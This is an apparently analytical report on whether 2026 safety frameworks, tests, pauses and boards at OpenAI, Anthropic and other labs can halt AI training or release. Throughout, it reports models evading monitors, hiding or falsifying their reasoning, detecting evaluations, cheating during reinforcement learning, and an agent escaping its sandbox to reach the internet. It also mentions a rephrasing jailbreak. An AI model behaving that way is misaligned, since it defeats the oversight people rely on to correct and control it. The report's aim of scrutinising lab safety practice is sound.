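The incidents also don't show how common untested internal use is. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought this and the missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents, but he didn't name any. The two labs that disclosed break-ins aren't necessarily worse than labs that have disclosed none, since a lab with weak monitoring may have missed one.

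### Testing during training

The labs' best answer to METR is that they already test throughout training, and there is some evidence for this. METR had its early version of Mythos 5.2 weeks before release, and OpenAI has published charts of how Astra's reasoning about being graded and monitored changed during training. Neither company leaves all its safety testing to the last week.

Early results can go out of date, though. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, so a test halfway through would have made the model look easier to monitor than it turned out to be. The complaint about testing older versions is therefore serious when a lab tests only an early version, because it hasn't tested the model it is releasing. But a lab that tests an early version and then repeats the important tests on the final one has done better than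 a lab that waits.

The auditor could tell these cases apart with two sets of results that include dates and version names. The auditor would also want to know who received the early set, since results that only the testing team saw couldn't have changed the training.

Even good outside tests have limits. OpenAI told METR about several internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid its misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use was catching problems. But if a later model shows fewer such problems, it may be better behaved or just better at avoiding the monitors. METR says testers can't tell which from ordinary access before release and need to see deep inside the lab's systems, which is one argument for placing evaluators within the labs.

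### Learning from a limited release

Labs also argue that some problems appear only in real use, so releasing a model to a few people first can be safer than testing it for longer. The record supports this argument. Monitored use, rather than the 24-hour check, exposed Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour. OpenAI based its monitoring of Astra's customers on the system it already used with its own staff.

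Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, giving access only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It planned to use its findings to help decide how to release later models. Limiting access to the most dangerous abilities has since become common. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users.

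How much a lab learns from a limited release depends on how long it lasts. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra to a small set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. A few days might be enough to reveal a broken filter, but not a problem that takes two months to find. OpenAI did keep the advanced hacking features restricted for longer.

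A limited release also exposes people and companies to problems the tests missed, so it works as testing only if someone is watching closely. An auditor can ask what the lab was looking for during the limited stage, who read the results, and whether those people had the results before the date set for wider release.

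## Checking whether safety findings can stop a training run or a release

A test result protects people only if someone who receives it has the power to act on it. Labs describe that power in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on them.

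### How a framework puts the work in order

A framework ties safety work to what models can do, regardless of the launch date. The lab names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests its models often enough to notice when one is approaching that ability. If a model reaches it before the safeguards are ready, someone has to stop work on that model.

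Anthropic's first framework had a margin for error. The company planned to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It wanted tests that would give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore still be below that level at the next, after growing fourfold.

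In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It also let six months of post-training improvements accumulate between full assessments, up from three, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes made it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was testing early enough.

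### What four labs have promised

The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 with OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Meta's from February 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Two situations that depend on rivals | "High" capability without safeguards blocks release; "Critical" also halts development | A critical capability without an adequate safety case blocks release | "High" risk blocks release; "Critical" risk stops development |
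| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives, advised by an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | Internal review councils | Senior executives |
| Training and internal use | Covers both, but mostly through reporting | Development, at "Critical" | Large-scale internal use, for models that can speed up AI research | Development, at "Critical" |
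| Can a rival's conduct loosen it? | Yes | Yes, with conditions | Yes | Indirectly |

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, Axios reported. A board member should ask Google DeepMind and Meta which versions of their safety policies are in force now.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Meta's thresholds cover only the dangers that its model would uniquely make possible, so if a rival releases an equally dangerous model first,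 the risk rating of Meta's model could fall.

Anthropic's promises depend the most on what rivals do. It promises to delay development and release if it is clearly ahead of everyone else in building a "highly capable" model and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

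Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead because two rivals are within a few months of it, and one of those rivals has weak safeguards. Most people who want a lab to be able to stop its work are worried about this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, which leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

The bar for "highly capable" is also high. A model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI would have to double the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the actual pace of progress, so it would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress steady.

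### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and split it into two parts. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own.

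Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. The company acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because it expected the disadvantages of keeping it to become too great, though it had not yet faced them.

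In return, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals and Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally, and in them Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted information that matters for judging the risk.

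The timing of Anthropic's Risk Reports limits their power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model, though it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to do the same, and staff can keep using the model in the meantime. Outside reviewers get the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and then have about 30 days to comment, so the company may already have acted by the time they respond. Anthropic would eventually like the outside review to come first.

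Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes at Anthropic, argues that the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic abandoned many of its commitments, including the one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up post, he concludes that the company now has almost no meaningful commitments about releases. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also judges that argument itself. Mowshowitz still sees some value in the Risk Reports, the roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board or the trust could veto a major advance.

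GovAI, a think tank, defends the change, with qualifications. It would rather a lab be honest about its constraints than keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. That is fair for promises that were going to fail anyway. But a company can always predict that a burdensome promise will fail, and a regulator who accepts the prediction loses the chance to find out whether it was right.

Anthropic had also made smaller changes before February. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. This was one of the few rules that directly addressed when safety work happens. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

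In May 2025, eight days before announcing that its next security standard was in force, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. The argument may be right, but because Anthropic made the change just before the standard took effect, people have reason to ask whether it could have met the original requirement.

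### Anthropic's roadmap as a schedule

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing any lab has published to a timetable for safety work. Anthropic archives past versions under *Previous goals*, so outsiders can compare the original wording and dates with what happened. The table combines this archive with the list of goals that Anthropic updated on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Original target | Result |
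|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal set |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun by 2 April |
| Study an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype to verify which model wrote an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
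| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as complete by 8 July |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded 10 July, retired 19 October |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
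| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a broad set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, expanded in October |

Anthropic considers six of the seven closed goals achieved. Its early completion of the goal for internal red-teaming, or finding weaknesses in its own systems, is the most impressive. The company built an automated system to defeat its filters for biological weapons and compared it with the best attacks from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic itself judged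 the result and has not yet published the detailed account it promised.

The delay to the secure research environment also has a reasonable explanation. In May, Anthropic moved people from that study to the broad security improvements, which it thought would do more good sooner. By the new deadline it had prototypes and an inventory of the controls it needed, but it had not concentrated on physical security.

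The only goal listed under alignment fared worst. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public constitution (the document describing how its Claude models should behave) within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it said the 90 days would instead start when it deployed a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but deployment comes after the internal change, so the public may have to wait longer for the update.

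Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its deadline. It had kept the constitution up to date and made interpretability a regular part of its alignment assessments, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. The data may have been clean, or the checks may have been weak. Anthropic has admitted elsewhere that its screening let some bad training tasks through.

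As a result, the roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic plans to publish more about which goals would work best. The same page still lists consistent alignment audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place when AI can automate research, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

Another problem is that the roadmap sets calendar deadlines for safeguards, whereas a framework requires them once a model reaches a certain capability. If automated research arrived in early 2027, the broad security improvements could still be months from their July deadline. Anthropic expects to have finished "most of" its goals by then, and the roadmap doesn't require it to wait for the rest.

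No other frontier lab seems to have published a roadmap that describes its own failures in this much detail. Anthropic deserves some credit for that. The other labs' schedules may be better or worse.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its training several times between July and October 2026. It had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

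| When | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 7 August | Tests could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Varied by job |
| By 18 August | Both of the above | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
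| September | A model reached the internet on 20 September | Training and use of the most capable models | Up to about a month |

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then checked each type of job before letting it resume. They strengthened the sandboxes, isolated riskier work from the internet and removed shared services that a model might exploit. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

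Under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert was serious, the safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they did not, they were expected to pause the run.

The rule failed its first public test in September. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the alert counted as serious, that was two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

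OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and temporarily stopped all use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company said training would stay paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked the system again to look for others. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that by 23 October OpenAI had tightened security, barred internet access and resumed training.

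### Did a safety finding stop the work, or did an accident?

The August decision about Astra is the best evidence that a test result can slow a lab down before an accident. OpenAI had named the "Critical" threshold in advance, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about the model the night before it announced the partial pause. It acted because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof.

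OpenAI was already overhauling its security after the break-in, so we can't tell from this example whether it would have reacted as strongly without the break-in. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement it cited the break-in and the Astra results as two reasons for urgency.

The pause was also narrower than the framework might suggest. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to pausing a model's development at the Critical threshold, but it let Astra work continue wherever that work met the stricter security rules. This was sensible if the controls were good, because some of the work was safety testing and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first. An auditor could ask which capability jobs continued and who approved them.

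OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the partial pause began. It confirmed the Critical rating only two days before the release, and in the same announcement judged the safeguards sufficient. Four weeks may have been enough time to make the safeguards adequate. But the quick release means that the framework delayed Astra without forcing OpenAI to choose between launching it and holding it back over an unsolved safety problem.

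The other pauses followed accidents, which fits the criticism that safety work is reactive, especially since the August improvements failed to prevent the September escape. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the first pause but hoped the next would come "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

Anthropic's record is similar. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, months before the incidents became public.

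These pauses weaken Anthropic's case for dropping its commitment to stop even if its rivals did not. Both companies stopped some training without a binding agreement that rivals would do the same, and both resumed within weeks. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back much less than an indefinite one, which the old commitment could have required.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that labs still needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventive controls. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some work but that neither was stopping.

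The pauses prove that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop a training run, but not that their safety staff can. In the example of Lab A and Lab B, the head of safety at Lab A could halt the run without asking permission. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives its safety team some of that power over individual runs, though the September failure shows that the team needs a working switch to use it. It is unclear whether anyone below the chief executive could have imposed the longer pauses.

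By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs that had disclosed a pause of this kind. Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs may have paused without announcing it, or may have had no reason to pause.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade in the institute's July 2026 index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

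Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with the institute's survey of the companies. Five companies answered the survey, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The grades therefore partly measure how much a company tells outsiders, and a lab with good internal safeguards could score badly if it published little.

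The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. Its panel included Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who are known to be seriously worried about advanced AI. Axios also quotes Mistral's objection that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls.

The panel's views matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause commitments. Careful people could disagree about whether Anthropic deserves a C+ or a B, and the panel's views probably affect how harshly it marks existential safety, the category where the whole industry scored worst. Anyone can check whether a company weakened a written promise by comparing the versions, and Anthropic's own changelog supports the reviewers' finding.

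The index came out before the August pauses, so the grades take no account of them. They also can't reflect OpenAI's September failure.

### Employees who doubt their models are safe to release

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). They said these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some insiders expected to solve this growing problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

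The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating during reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safety rules. They also show less of their reasoning, and the most advanced have sometimes written misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people checking. This would undermine any safety framework, because testers won't stop a model that has persuaded them it is below the framework's threshold.

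The two dozen employees, whom Mills does not name, are a small fraction of the staff at these companies. Their account of a wider mood is still credible because it agrees with what senior safety researchers at Anthropic have said under their own names. It is weaker evidence about the companies' decisions, because the employees' fear that executives will choose profit over safety is a prediction. A dated example of a safety recommendation being overruled would be much stronger evidence.

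Employees at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rules that apply only at release would never take effect for those models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and pointed out that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

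### What boards and trusts can do

Company law gives a board of directors the final say over management. Directors can refuse to approve a release, order a training run to stop, or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits.

The safety committee of OpenAI's board can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own rules would allow that release. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025.

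At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any training or release that depends on it. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The trust elects a majority of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

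The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. This gives them a real veto over the excuse that worries critics most. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, which probably includes deciding whether an argument relies on rivals heavily enough to need approval.

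Directors can also loosen the rules they are supposed to enforce. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's policy, after consultation with the trust. If the company followed this procedure in February, the board approved removing the commitment to stop.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers work inside much larger companies whose founders hold most of the shareholder votes. The boards of these companies have the same general powers over management, but the founders could remove a director who defied them.

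No board or trust seems to have publicly stopped a training run or release at a frontier lab. The most dramatic use of a board's power, OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023, was reversed after five days, and the directors gave his lack of candour as the reason, not a test result. Boards may have delayed models in private. Their minutes would show whether they did, and whether the directors saw the safety findings before or after management decided.

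## Why safety work tends to react rather than lead

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety frameworks, monitoring staff and boards with the power to intervene. Yet most of the big changes they made that year followed a break-in or an escape. Competition and money could explain this, but the causes could also be more innocent. Safety is hard to measure, and some problems may be impossible to study until a model is capable enough to have them.

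### Competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. Only the winner's level of care affects whether the result is a success or a disaster.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
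| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI | 0 to µ |
| s | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning | 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster) |
| µ | How much skill matters compared with cutting corners | Above 0 |

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

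Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses total safety, its score is −0.2, and B can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. That gives B an expected value of about 0.7. B would get only 0.5 if A won, so B gives up some safety, and A has to respond.

| A's safety | A's score | B's safety if it just overtakes A | B's value if it overtakes | B's value if A wins |
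|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

B stops gaining from trying to catch up when A's safety falls to 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.3 / 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. A wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. B never builds anything, but it makes A's AI more dangerous by being close behind. Both teams would be better off if A were completely safe and B let it win. A's expected value would then be 1 instead of 0.6, and B's would be 0.5 instead of 0.3.

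If A's lead were only 0.1, its safety level would drop to 0.2. If its lead were 0.5 or more, it could choose total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens on average when each team's capability is random. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
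| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so these figures aren't forecasts. If µ is 4, meaning skill matters much more than cutting corners, the figure for two fully hostile teams that know each other's capability falls from 67 to 23 percent.

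The surprising result is that AI development is safest when labs don't know how capable they or their rivals are. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today independent testers rank new models soon after release, so labs have a fair idea of where they stand, though not of what their rivals have yet to release.

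The assumption that one team wins and the race ends fits today's labs less well. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's expected listing, PitchBook's analysts estimate that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months and think customers are slower to switch. On that view, a lab that waits a month loses some sales but can try again with the next model. The labs may still believe in a single winner, even if customer behavior doesn't support that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

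Enmity also varies widely. Amodei is much more worried about authoritarian states building powerful AI first than about an American rival doing it. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells competing models. According to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026), Amazon's researchers got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, then took this to the White House, and an export control followed. Amazon may have been worried, or it may have wanted to hurt a competitor. Either way, Anthropic was worse off because a rival reported its weak safeguard, which can't happen in the race model.

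There is some direct evidence that competition puts pressure on safety work inside labs. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Several safety frameworks also let a lab relax its rules if a rival does.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are weak evidence against the race model, even though neither company waited for the others to stop. The model predicts that a leader will use its lead for safety, and a lab that is months ahead can pause for a few weeks and still be ahead. A pause longer than a lab's lead would be much stronger evidence that competition doesn't determine how careful the lab is.

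### Competing on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks labs can also compete to be responsible, which he calls the "Race to the Top". His evidence comes from recruiting. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

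This is plausible, but it is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. An auditor at Google DeepMind or Meta could check it by comparing the reasons candidates gave for declining offers with the dates of later policy changes. The public record fits his account in one respect, since 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. Some of those companies and Anthropic have since loosened theirs, so labs may copy each other in weakening safety frameworks as well as in adopting them.

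Armstrong and colleagues left reputation out of their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose better recruits and loyal customers make up for half the speed that a team loses by being careful. A team's score is then c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling µ. Team A in the example could then justify total safety. For two fully hostile teams that know each other's capability, the average chance of disaster would fall from 67 to 42 percent, a large improvement but still a terrible risk.

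Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but objects to the strategy around it. He argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so it pulls other companies into that race as well as the race to the top on safety. He considers Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the companies they turn down a false impression of how much the practice matters.

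Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a lab in second place can still raise other labs' standards, though less effectively. His case for staying in front therefore depends on how much influence a lab loses by being second, which he does not estimate.

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) raises a different worry, that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. People who are sure they are more careful than others can justify moving quickly.

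### Money

Labs sign computing contracts years ahead, and the chips cost the same whether or not the model trained on them is ready to sell. Labs need revenue to pay for these contracts, and new models help bring it in, so the finance department can estimate the cost of each week of delay.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 and updated in November, shows the amounts involved. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Computing costs were 58 percent of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), or roughly $9.8 billion. The company had also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Another $150 billion to $175 billion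 of estimated compute payments falls outside that total, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can pay all this only if it keeps growing very fast.

Suppose a new model would increase sales by 10 percent. At the third-quarter rate, holding it back for a month would cost Anthropic about $570 million. A two-month delay would cost more than a year of safety compute, if that compute now costs about $1 billion a year. A lab may therefore find it much easier to pay for more safety research than to wait for the results. This could be one reason why a lab can spend heavily on safety while its safety work still lags behind its capability work.

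But Anthropic isn't short of cash. Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for computing at the third-quarter rate for more than three years. It doesn't need any particular launch to cover its near-term bills. If it is hurrying releases for financial reasons, the pressure comes from the growth it has promised.

A stock-market listing could add to that pressure. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. It cites reports that the company wants a valuation of $2 trillion, about 31 times its annualised revenue in July. Anyone who buys at that price is betting on rapid growth. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

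Public shareholders couldn't order Anthropic to release a model. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. But shareholders can sell their stock, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive to raise money for chips.

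Claude Mythos is the best evidence against the money explanation. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that the model was too risky for public release, even though the company was reportedly preparing for an IPO that year. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance but thought it could benefit the company. Anthropic was then valued at about $380 billion, and its next reported valuation, which Morningstar uses, was $965 billion. Withholding the model may have reduced sales, but it didn't deter investors. The decision is therefore hard to interpret, because a company can hold back a model out of caution and also benefit from a reputation for being cautious.

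Other labs face different financial pressures. According to Epoch AI's figures for parts of 2025, computing made up 57 percent of expenses at MiniMax and 62 percent at Z.ai, and Z.ai was mostly paying for research on models that had not yet earned anything. OpenAI was also preparing to list in 2026, and it released Astra 27 days after partly pausing work on it. Google DeepMind has less need for each model to cover its costs because its parent company makes large profits from advertising. It still released four models in seven weeks, so debt and shareholders can't be the only reason labs hurry.

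No lab seems to have published evidence that it moved a launch to meet a revenue target, but an auditor could look for such evidence in the sales forecasts. If a forecast made before the safety tests finished already includes a launch date, the testers were working to a deadline that others were counting on for sales.

### Measuring something that didn't happen

A team that improves a model's coding can show its managers a higher benchmark score within weeks, while a team that prevents a disaster has nothing to show because the disaster didn't happen.

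Suppose there are five labs, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident every year, and a new safeguard cuts that to 1 percent. The chance that all five get through a year without an accident is 90 percent without the safeguard and 95 percent with it. Over ten years, the chances are 36 and 61 percent, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the safeguard had worked. A manager deciding how to divide chips between the capability team and the safety team would therefore have a score to support the first team's request but only an argument to support the second's.

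Labs try to get around this by testing models in situations designed to tempt them into misbehaving. But a model can score well either because it behaves better or because it recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its example of why test results need checking. Anthropic's interpretability researchers helped investigate by altering the model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being evaluated.

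Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also relies on its models to do a growing share of its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine the research meant to detect them.

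Some safety work is easy to measure, though. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports only "moderate confidence" that the company could find weaknesses in its filters as well as its bug bounty did. The company could tell when it had succeeded because it could compare its automated system's results with the bounty's. Labs can also count common failures, such as cheating on coding tasks. Rare failures and those that a model hides are the hardest to measure.

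### Choosing research that pays off within 18 months

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. Its main aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, though it continues some basic science.

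Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could tackle directly, and wanted to measure their progress with experiments. They believed this approach had already proved more promising.

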